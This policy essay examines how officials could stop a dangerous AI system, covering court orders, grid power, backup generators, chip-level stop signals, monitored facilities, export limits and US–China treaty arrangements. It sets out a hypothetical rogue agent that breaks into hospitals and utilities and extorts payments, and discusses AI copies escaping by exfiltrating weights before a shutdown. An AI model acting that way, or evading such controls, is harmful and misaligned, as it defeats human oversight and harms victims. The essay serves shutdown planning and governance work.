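Colgan and colleagues concentrate on a middle-range case, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that officials can identify, but the developer cannot turn the system off. They chose it because the developer could deal with a minor incident, and officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency.

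In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it as an agent on leased capacity at a colocation data centre, a building that many companies share. The licence limits what the firm may build but gives the model's developer no control over the finished agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong, and nobody has a complete list of the accounts the agent can use.

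This case is plausible but narrow. It requires an agent that stays where it is and a building operator who fails to act, since a willing operator could switch the machines off without involving the utility. The white paper acknowledges that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before officials find it and issue an order.

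### The route through the courts

If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is a court order, and that cutting grid power is at best a weak backstop. The order could compel the data centre's operator to shut the machines down, and the operator can also turn off the backup generators. But a court order takes time, and Heatmap News notes that an agent might copy itself elsewhere during the case.

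A US federal court can quickly issue a temporary restraining order, without first hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. But government lawyers would still need a legal claim, a defendant and enough evidence to persuade a judge who may never have handled an AI case. They could prepare much of this beforehand. Model court papers and a list of data centre operators' emergency contacts would cost little and might save a day or more.

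How much a day's delay matters depends on the agent. If the agent in the white paper's example broke into 300 organisations over four weeks, it would average about eleven a day. A two-day wait for a judge would mean roughly twenty more victims, which is bad but not a reason to give up on courts. If an agent could move to computers outside the building within minutes, a court order would probably come too late.

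The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but they are poorly suited to disconnecting a single customer. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order the "temporary" connection of power plants or transmission facilities during a war or an emergency, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review.

The department has used emergency orders on data centres, but only to help the grid. Between May and July 2026 it issued six that allowed two large grid operators to make data centres switch to their own generators during heat waves, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. The operators had not needed to use them by then. Such an order takes a data centre off the grid but leaves its computers running, so it would not stop an AI agent.

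Courts also review these powers. In September a federal appeals court ruled against an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open (Proctor, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Michigan Coal-Fired Plant Operating*). The plant had been running under a series of such orders since May 2025, so a utility may obey emergency orders for more than a year before a court rejects one. In a real emergency, officials might count on a utility to obey a shutdown order in the same way, but this would be risky because a utility that doubted the order's legality could refuse, and its lawyers would have no precedent to guide them.

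### What happens when a data centre loses the grid

Data centres have batteries and generators to keep their computers running during a power failure. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. This has happened on a large scale in Virginia, which has an unusually high concentration of data centres.

During a grid disturbance there in 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand disappeared. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the grid's reliability, found in its *Incident Review* that the data centres had switched to backup power. According to the American Public Power Association, the customers' own protective equipment disconnected them, and the utility's equipment disconnected no customers.

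A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. A transmission line failed in Ashburn, Virginia, and data centres across the region switched to backup power, according to POWER Magazine. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group of data centres, using 1,099 megawatts, to disconnect too. PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic, reported that it lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand in total without warning. That was nearly 4% of demand on its system at the time. PJM brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes.

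Nobody was trying to turn the computers off in either event, but the backup systems would probably respond the same way if a utility cut the power deliberately. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has put the total capacity of backup generators at American data centres at 35 gigawatts, according to E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*. Officials could block fuel deliveries and wait, but an agent at a site with two days of diesel could keep running for those two days.

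Some new data centres may have no grid connection to cut. By October 2026, developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres, according to *Clean energy’s role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026). Many of these plants may never be built, but a utility could not cut power to a data centre that ran on one.

The July event is also relevant to planning a nationwide halt. If American sites use three-quarters of the roughly 10 gigawatts that AI chips draw worldwide, turning them all off at once would remove about 7.5 gigawatts of demand, twice what PJM lost, though spread over several grids. Officials could avoid most of the shock by warning grid operators and shutting the sites down in stages over an hour or two.

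### Where else officials could stop a system

Cutting the electricity is only one way to stop an AI system. In their November explainer, Feldgoise and colleagues describe several levels at which somebody could intervene, from the hardware to the software and networks through which the system acts. They call whoever has technical control at a given level the "intervention owner". Each level offers narrow and broad actions. For example, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many.

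The times in this table are rough estimates, and assume that the owner is willing and knows what to stop.

| Level | Who holds the control | How fast it could act | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The developer or whoever serves the model | Seconds to minutes | Nothing else if it blocks one user; every customer's work if it blocks all |
| Cloud | The cloud company | Minutes | Anything else the customer runs on the suspended machines |
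| Network | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the data centre's operator | Minutes for one address; possibly days for every route | Other services at the same addresses |
| Chip | Whoever runs the server | Minutes | Other work using that chip |
| Data centre | The building's operator | Minutes to an hour, including backup power | Every customer in the building |

Blocking the network contains the system but leaves the model running. That may be enough in an emergency, and it lets investigators study the machine. Blocking model access works well against a criminal using a commercial service, but it doesn't affect a copy on somebody else's hardware.

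Authorities could eventually stop data-centre chips within about a minute if, as Nitzberg suggested to Hall, each chip needed a message from them every minute to keep running. This would be much faster than waiting for the operating licences, which last for days, to expire, but it would also cause more accidental stoppages.

If one message in a million failed to arrive, a chip that needs 525,600 messages a year (one a minute) would stop by mistake about once every two years. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 14 such stoppages a day, and a single stopped chip can interrupt a large training run. Designers would therefore have to let chips miss several messages before stopping. A 15-minute grace period would cover most brief network faults and still stop the chips much sooner than a court could.

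### From detection to a confirmed stop

Before ordering a shutdown, officials have to find the least disruptive action that would halt the incident, work out who can take it and how to contact them, and decide how to check that it worked. Feldgoise and colleagues set out these questions in general terms. Suppose, as an example, that a firm rents 64 H100s from a cloud company to run a licensed model as an agent, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers.

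1. **Detection, 9:00.** The hospital's security staff notice an intruder that works faster than a person could. They report the internet address it is using to the cloud company and to federal officials.
2. **Location, 11:00.** The cloud company matches the address to a customer and the customer to 64 chips in one building. Nobody knows yet which model is involved, but this does not prevent a stop.
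3. **Choice, 11:15.** The model's developer has no control over the licensed copy. Cutting power to the building would stop thousands of other customers' work. Suspending the firm's account would stop the 64 chips and whatever else the firm runs there, so officials ask for that.
4. **Stop, 11:30.** The cloud company agrees, using its ordinary terms of service. It freezes the machines without erasing them, which preserves the evidence and lets the firm resume work if the alarm was false.
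5. **Clean-up, by evening.** The hospital and any other victims cancel the credentials the agent has taken, since a copy running elsewhere could still use them.
6. **Confirmation, three days later.** The cloud company has checked that the chips are idle, that the customer has no other machines running the agent, and that no large files left before the suspension. The hospital has seen no further intrusions.

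The agent on these chips stops after two and a half hours, most of which is spent finding it. Confirming that no other copy is active takes far longer, so an official could not know at 11:30 whether the shutdown had succeeded.

The example goes smoothly because the cloud company keeps good records and wants to help. If it refused, officials would have to go to a judge. If the firm had rented the chips through a reseller, or the agent were passing its traffic through other organisations' computers, the second step might take days. Both Kahana and Dylan Baker told Hall that better monitoring was key to catching incidents before they get out of control. The timeline supports them, since cutting the two hours of searching to ten minutes would save far more time than a faster off switch.

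### Who should give the order

Someone also has to decide when to use a shutdown power. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warned in October that proposals for kill switches left it dangerously unclear who would press them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. They cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

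Colgan and colleagues make almost the opposite criticism of current proposals, which they say focus on who should decide and pay too little attention to how anyone would carry out the decision. Both criticisms can be fair. The AI Kill Switch Act names a decision-maker, but that person could still have poor judgement, and even a good decision can fail if nobody manages to shut off the generator.

The simplest arrangement would leave the decision to the company running the model. It knows the system best and can act within minutes. But it would lose money and customers by stopping, the problem that Vermeer raised with Hall. Some people in the industry seem to acknowledge this problem. In September Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of making kill switches mandatory.

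Officials could abuse this power, for example by closing a service that the government's critics relied on, or by threatening to close a company that had refused the government a contract. An order given in good faith can also do more than intended. For example, the June export controls on Anthropic's models led to American users losing access too.

Supporters of the kill-switch bill can reply that officials are already using laws written for other purposes, and that a specific law would at least define the grounds for an order and let companies appeal. This is a good argument for a specific law. Whether it prevented abuse would depend on how quickly courts heard appeals, because a company could lose its customers before it won its case.

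Mistaken stop orders would be common even if officials were good at their job. Suppose they receive 1,000 alarming reports in a year, and only five concern systems that need to be stopped. If they correctly order a stop in 95% of the real cases and mistakenly order one in 2% of the others, they will issue about 25 orders, and 20 of these will be mistakes. The policy is still worthwhile if each correct stop prevents more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken one causes. That standard is much easier to meet when an order suspends one account for a day than when it closes a data centre.

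This is the best argument for trying narrow measures first and requiring stronger evidence for broader ones. The argument is weaker when the danger is spreading quickly, because each failed narrow measure uses up time.

Under due process, a company would normally expect a hearing before the government closed part of its business, but an emergency may not allow time for one. American law already allows the hearing to come afterwards in some dangerous industries. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after it learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. The commission licensed the plant, had inspectors there and employed engineers who understood it. An agency that first learned about a data centre during a crisis would be in a much weaker position to order a shutdown before holding a hearing.

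### Hospitals and other bystanders

A shutdown may harm people who depend on the system and have done nothing wrong. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure faster than anyone is managing the risks. McEachran (2026) similarly argues in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt businesses' daily work around the world and that they need a plan for it.

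A hospital might use one company's model to schedule operations and summarise patients' records. If that model is the dangerous one, officials cannot stop it without disrupting the hospital. If the dangerous system merely runs in the same building as the hospital's service, officials can avoid that disruption by turning off only the dangerous system's chips instead of cutting the building's power. The ability to turn off 64 chips and leave the rest of a building running therefore protects bystanders as well as being convenient for the owner.

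Supporters of shutdown powers can argue that hospitals already prepare for computer failures and ransomware, and that any important service should be able to survive the loss of one supplier. Moving services to an older version of a model, as the bill proposes, would also help if the older version did not have the same fault. But these preparations cost money, and a hospital may not make them for an event that has never happened. As organisations rely more on AI without a substitute, officials will become more reluctant to order a stop. A legal requirement for critical services to keep a working alternative would make the switch more usable, and would also help in an ordinary outage.

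### What a monitored facility would change

Moving AI chips into monitored facilities is meant to make them easier to shut down. A monitored facility with a tested disconnect would remove some of the obstacles to a shutdown that Colgan and colleagues describe in the Brown white paper, but it would barely affect others.

**Finding the agent** would be easier if it were inside such a facility. A register of chips would show officials where the hardware is but not who is using it, so the operator would also have to record which customer was renting each group of chips at any given time. Representative Josh Gottheimer said of AI agents in September that "nobody can see them or verify who built them", according to McEachran, and the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would ask a federal agency to develop standards for controlling them. Such standards could help connect an agent's activity to an account,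 and a register could then connect the account to a building.

The agent in the white paper's example might run on a cluster of sixteen H100s or fewer, which would never appear in the register under MIRI's draft treaty. To cover that case, regulators would need to lower the registration threshold or require small owners to identify themselves when an incident is traced to them.

**Backup power** is the obstacle a monitored facility could remove most completely. The disconnect should sit between the servers and every power source, so that opening it cuts off the batteries, the generators and any private gas plant as well as the grid. Operators already test whether their backup power comes on. Inspectors could run a shutdown drill to test whether it stays off, by turning off one hall with the generators available and timing how long its chips kept running. They could do this during planned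 maintenance, when few customers would notice.

Even with an off switch installed, an inspector may have no **legal authority** to use it. Governments could make obeying stop orders a condition of operating a monitored facility, as regulators do with nuclear plants. The operator would then have agreed to the procedure in advance, and officials would not have to interpret an electricity law broadly or get a court order at night. Congress would have to pass this requirement, so the obstacle would remain unless the law that set up the facilities included that requirement.

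**Disagreement over whether to act** would remain. Inspectors could give officials earlier and better evidence, and drills would teach everyone whom to call, but the person in charge would still have to judge whether an agent's odd behaviour was a software bug or a loss of control. A facility that could stop only one customer's chips would at least lower the stakes of that decision. An official who is 30% sure of a danger might reasonably freeze 64 chips for a day but would be unlikely to close a whole site.

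**Copies of the AI running elsewhere** are the most serious remaining problem. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that a smarter-than-human AI could have code running somewhere else before its operators noticed it had tried to escape. Disconnecting the original site would not affect that code.

A monitored facility could reduce the chance of this by limiting how quickly data leaves. At 10 gigabits a second, a one-terabyte file of model weights would leave in 13 minutes, before most officials could respond. If the facility limited each customer to 100 megabits a second, the same transfer would take 22 hours. Each customer could still send more than 12 million characters of text a second, so most text services could continue normally, though video services might not. Limiting outgoing data is probably the most useful addition to an off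 switch, because it gives people time to decide whether to use it.

The limit would not help with models that anyone can already download, or with copies that a developer had licensed to other firms. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and thinks the second kind calls for immediate investment in making society harder for an AI to attack. Once copies had spread widely, regaining control would be close to impossible. Vermeer has explored using AI agents to track down and disrupt a rogue system, which Hall calls far more speculative than cutting power or network connections.

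An American disconnect would also not stop a copy running in another country. The United States could ask that country's government to shut the machines down, but in an emergency it would rely on officials who might never have seen the evidence and might want the model for themselves.

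## 2025 to December 2026: which countries would have to take part

One country's off switch cannot shut down copies of an AI system abroad, and during a long halt foreign developers would catch up and keep going. Anyone who wants a working off switch therefore has to decide which other countries need to take part, and whether one country should be able to shut down another's chips.

### What stopping alone would buy

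In their 2025 draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are estimates of how long others would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped, and nobody knows how far that point is from superintelligence.

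Evidence on models from late 2026 fits the six-month figure fairly well. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best American models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, in July, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). By 3 December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Released models are an imperfect guide because leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese companies may too.

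The hardware gap is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took Colossus 2 three months would take the Chinese site about three and a half years. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, the Chinese site could get the same result in a three-month run after about two and a half years. If they cut it to a tenth each year, the wait would be about 14 months.

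Imitation of stronger models probably explains part of the difference between the two gaps, and smuggled chips also contribute. But if American companies stopped, Chinese developers would have no new American models to imitate, so they might match the paused frontier in six months and then advance more slowly than the Americans would have. Six months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long the American lead would last, but it probably underestimates how long the pause would delay superintelligence.

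China is also becoming less dependent on American chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. An off switch built only into Nvidia's chips would therefore miss a growing share of Chinese AI. China may still need Nvidia to train frontier models, which is harder than serving users.

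The estimate for a joint American and Chinese pause is harder to check. Any country can download an open-weight model that is only months behind the frontier, but developing a more capable one takes a large cluster, and most of the advanced clusters are in the United States, so a third country would have to buy or rent more chips. The estimated couple of years could become considerably longer if the United States and China stopped supplying those chips, and shorter if they paused their own developers while their chip companies kept selling abroad.

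### A council of two

MIRI's draft treaty would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues chose them because they lead in AI and no agreement could work without them. A small council can also change the rules quickly. Other states with significant power over AI development could join the council later, and the treaty would be open to all states.

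In a later LessWrong post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team explains how the agreement would handle changes in technology and withdrawals by members. The treaty's technical body could immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster or the list of restricted research. These changes would last 30 days unless the council objected. A country that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and the remaining members could still act against it if it then raced to build superintelligence.

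The withdrawal rule would be useful against a small country. Against the United States or China, it would depend on the withdrawing country's cooperation, because the chips would be on that country's territory and the other side could not remove them without risking a war. A two-member council would also have nobody to break a tie.

But a larger council would not solve the underlying problem, since neither government is likely to let a majority of other countries decide what happens to its data centres. The two-member council at least gives power to the governments that could wreck the agreement by leaving. American critics of the treaty will point out that it would give up the US lead and might expose sensitive information, and Scher and colleagues concede both points.

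### Leaving some countries out

The MIRI team argues that a coalition can succeed without every country joining if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is its reply to the many people who object that any country outside the treaty could build superintelligence while the members waited.

Such a coalition would withhold AI chips and chip-making equipment from outsiders. It would also control other necessary parts, such as high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. Members would monitor their own data centres to stop outsiders from renting access to the chips there. They would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or staff banned research anywhere, so that a laboratory could not escape the rules by moving.

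Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing for permitted uses. Poorer members would also get technical help, and richer members would pay for part of their monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and other trade restrictions. If one of them moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

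The team also expects outsiders' chips to wear out and become obsolete. This would help less than it seems unless research slowed as well. Suppose that each year a country loses a fifth of its computing capacity while methods become three times as efficient. After three years it would have about half its original capacity, but could get results that would once have needed almost 14 times that original capacity. The coalition therefore needs its research ban at least as much as its chip embargo, but it has little power to police research in countries that have refused to join.

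MIRI's team cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as precedents. North Korea is an awkward precedent because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, endured the sanctions and built nuclear weapons anyway. The nuclear regime survived that failure, but MIRI's proposed regime might not survive a similar one, since the team says that a single reckless project could undo everyone else's caution.

The chip supply chain gives the coalition a better chance than nuclear inspectors had, but only if China joins. The team says China is trying to reproduce every step of the chain, though slowly. The coalition could do without most other countries. For an emergency switch, a coalition of the main chip owners would already cover most places where a large system could run.

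### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

A coalition could also start with American allies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement that would deny advanced AI chips to any state without adequate rules for frontier AI. An International AI Agency would decide which states met the standard. Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

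1. Members give each advanced chip a unique number and record its transfers in a register. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to begin.
2. They make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and audit holders at random.
3. They require security features on new chips, which could include location checks and remote enforcement.
4. They stop selling to states that do not take part in the agency's system.

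Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part, because they control the supply chain. Belfield argues that buyers could not simply stockpile chips beforehand, since each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. The rules would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Belfield designed the agreement to govern continued development, so it includes no halt. Still, its first two phases would create the chip register that an off switch needs, and its third could include a switch. The agreement would require less of its members than MIRI's treaty. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). If that coalition ever forms, a chip register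 would be a sensible early project.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, would divide the world into states that are allowed advanced chips and states that are not, and could antagonise China. He answers that American export controls already do much of this, and that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. That offer is less valuable to China now that Huawei's chips are in commercial use. It would probably have more effect on the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import large numbers of chips.

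### Shared data centres and a minority's switch

A more centralised design would gather most frontier chips into a few secure sites under an international organisation. The organisation would develop advanced models there and let member states use them for approved purposes. It could respond to violations by cutting a state off from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from computing in general.

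Member states would also have their own off-switches. Perhaps 30% of them, voting together, could shut down a site even if the organisation or a superpower objected. The sites would be far from cities, so that a government could destroy one as a last resort without killing many people. The model for the organisation is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which, soon after the Second World War, France, West Germany and four neighbours pooled two industries essential to war.

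This solves the council's problem of a tie, since neither the United States nor China could block a stop. For the same reason, neither would be eager to join. The United States would have to hand over the world's largest collection of AI chips and accept that a minority of other members could turn them off. Shared ownership also wouldn't settle who controlled the building, because the host country's soldiers could quickly seize it. The design makes more sense for countries with few chips, which would gain access to better models and a say over the dangerous ones.

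### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Rivals may be able to stop each other's AI projects without any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the superintelligence and would endanger everyone if it lost control. A government that expected sabotage would have little reason to start such a project.

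The possible attacks escalate in stages. States would begin by spying on developers, then covertly damage training runs or make chips fail more often. They would next launch open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then attack them physically, and finally turn to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, which would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and leave the project exposed to insiders and hackers.

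They consider this the default situation and prefer it to a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would assume the other was cheating. This is a serious objection to a halt that relies on promises. MIRI's treaty, published later that year, is meant to address it with inspectors, chip tracking and the threat of force.

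Deterrence by sabotage works only if a government can tell that a rival's project has become dangerous. This is the recognition problem again, but for an outside observer. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's willingness to attack to be common knowledge so that nobody misreads an attack. But they also recommend methods that leave few signs, which won't deter a developer who blames a failed training run on bad luck. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war as High in a future of mutual sabotage.

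Sabotage and monitored facilities could still support each other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections, and that inspections would spare data centres that only serve consumers from attack. They also want governments to know where high-end chips are. A chip register could therefore be a first step for governments that believe in either deterrence or treaties.

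### What states could check, and how soon

All of these arrangements except crude sabotage depend on what one government can find out about another's computers. Harack, Trager and colleagues compare several kinds of agreement in an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. They deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can train large models across scattered sites, methods improve quickly, armies and spies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work.

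| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool computing for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect computing emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

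The third row is the closest to an emergency off switch, and it has one of the least encouraging forecasts because it is hard to detect an emergency inside a rival's computers. Confirming that chips are off is much easier, since an inspector can stand next to them. The second row favours shared data centres, which would be among the easier arrangements to verify if governments were willing to build them.

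To check what a data centre computes without exposing its secrets, Harack and colleagues would use cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short code calculated from a piece of data. It reveals nothing about the data, but anyone who later changes the data can no longer make it match the code. The check would work like this:

1. As the data centre runs a job, trusted equipment produces commitments for the program and its data, and the inspecting state keeps them.
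2. Later, the operator loads the original program and data into a neutral data centre that both states have built and guarded together.
3. The neutral data centre confirms that they match the commitments.
4. It runs tests to see whether the job broke the rules, and tells both states only the result.

Some leading AI chips already have features that could produce the commitments. Engineers could also attach new devices to the network cables. Harack and colleagues think these might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features on the chips would take years to spread, and a rival would struggle to prove that the features hid no other function.

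According to this forecast, two hostile governments could check each other's declared data centres within a few years. They would still need satellites and spies to look for undeclared ones. A joint pause without wider enforcement might last only a couple of years, so it could end before these checks are ready. The forecast assumes serious effort from governments, and five years of half-hearted effort would produce much less.

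### Who should hold the switch

Suppose the United States and China can both stop the world's monitored chips, and they decide independently whether to do so. Suppose each has a 0.8 probability of pressing the switch when there is a real danger and a 0.05 probability when there is a false alarm.

If either can order a stop, the switch fails in a real emergency only when both fail to press it, a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. It misfires unless both ignore the false alarm, a probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. If both must agree, the probability of failure in a real emergency rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, and the probability of a misfire falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The table applies the same individual probabilities to two rules with more members.

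| Who can order a stop | Works in a real emergency | Misfires in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two states | 96% | 9.75% |
| Both of two states | 64% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three states | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| Any three of ten states | More than 99.9% | 1.2% |

The choice between the two-state rules depends on how common real emergencies are and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Letting either state act catches an extra 32% of real emergencies but causes mistaken stops in an extra 9.5% of false alarms. If one alarm in ten is real, letting either state act is worthwhile when missing an emergency is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a mistaken stop. If one in a hundred is real, missing an emergency has to be about 29 times as bad. People who fear extinction would accept either ratio, but a government that mainly fears losing a trade war would accept neither.

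The risk of a mistaken stop also grows with each false alarm. After ten false alarms, the chance of at least one mistaken stop is 64% if either state can act and about 2.5% if both must agree. A switch that mistakenly closed the world's data centres every few years would soon lose political support.

The best argument for giving a minority of states the switch is that adding members seems to improve both columns. But the improvement depends on states deciding independently, and governments share intelligence, watch the same news and vote with their allies. If two states always reached the same conclusion, both two-state rules would work 80% of the time and misfire 5% of the time. Similarly, ten states that voted in two blocs would behave much more like two states than ten.

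A state might also press the switch to gain an advantage. Suppose one government would use 30% of false alarms as an excuse to stop its rival. Misfires would then rise from 9.75% to 33.5% if either government could act alone, but only to 1.5% if both had to agree. Plan A's chip software is open to this abuse because it would let either government halt the chips. A state that profits from the technology may instead refuse to press the switch at all. If its chance of acting in a real emergency fell from 0.8 to 0.4, a switch that needed both states would work only 32% of the time.

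A treaty could reduce these problems by setting different rules for stops of different length and scope. Either state might be able to order a three-day stop of one identified system, while a longer or wider stop would need both states to agree. A government that ordered a stop could have to show its evidence within those three days, and lose the power to order stops for a year if a technical panel found that it had no evidence. A mistaken stop would then last days instead of months, and a government would gain little by ordering one opportunistically. Each government could also keep an unrestricted switch for its own data centres without anyone else's consent.

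### What governments were saying by December 2026

The American and Chinese leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. The Next Web (2026) reported a month later that few details had emerged. In September the leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

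They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). President Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

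**The United States** has been much less willing to support global AI institutions or rules. In September it asked the G20 to create no new institutions for governing AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). In Shenzhen Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The G20 request does not cover shutting AI down, but if Washington held to it, there would be no international agency to inspect data centres or certify chip buyers. A direct arrangement with China looks less remote, since Trump has already made several smaller ones.

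**China** presents itself as a supporter of international cooperation on AI. In Shenzhen, President Xi urged China and the United States to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two countries agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". In July, China had founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 member nations, not including the United States (Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). A researcher at CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia, noted that Chinese rhetoric about the organisation emphasises development and closing the gap between countries with AI and those without.

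The principle of human control could justify an off switch, but Xi's appeal, as reported, does not propose one or offer to let anyone count China's chips. Chips came up around the Shenzhen meeting as a trade dispute. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that large disagreements over chips and export controls remained. A government that sees chip tracking as a way to keep it weak will not easily accept tracking as a safety measure.

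**Britain** made the most specific proposal. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and "step in".
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
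- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The text doesn't mention chips or shutdown. "Step in" could refer to a tested off switch or only to an engineer correcting a model. The second and third guardrails could help officials learn sooner about incidents like OpenAI's.

Burnham's first task is to win agreement on technical standards for advanced AI, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on Politico's reporting. The article lists three obstacles: American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish details of possible standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December. A standard for shutdown drills would fit the first guardrail and would be a far smaller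 request than a treaty on chips.

Parts of this diplomacy resemble the opening stages of MIRI's hypothetical route to a treaty. The American and Chinese governments have agreed on a line of communication and a promise about military uses, but they have not agreed to track chips.

### The sceptics' case

**States would cheat.** The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous bioweapons programme. A government that expected AI to decide the next war would have an even stronger motive to cheat. Supporters can reply that the convention had no inspections, so its failure is better evidence about unverified promises than about verified ones, and that large clusters are easier to detect than laboratories. This reply is convincing for sites that use as much power as a town but weak for clusters of a few hundred chips, so it supports an emergency switch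 for major developers better than it supports a permanent ban.

**Armies would not admit inspectors.** Both sides would want to exempt military data centres, and an exempt site with 10,000 H100s could complete a banned training run within days. Harack and colleagues suggest that states keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment, so that inspectors would see less of it. They also propose research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the army moved them to a secret location. Soviet resistance to on-site inspections held up arms control agreements for years, but new ways of verifying missiles eventually helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Negotiators on AI may not have that much time, and talks could easily fail over military exemptions.

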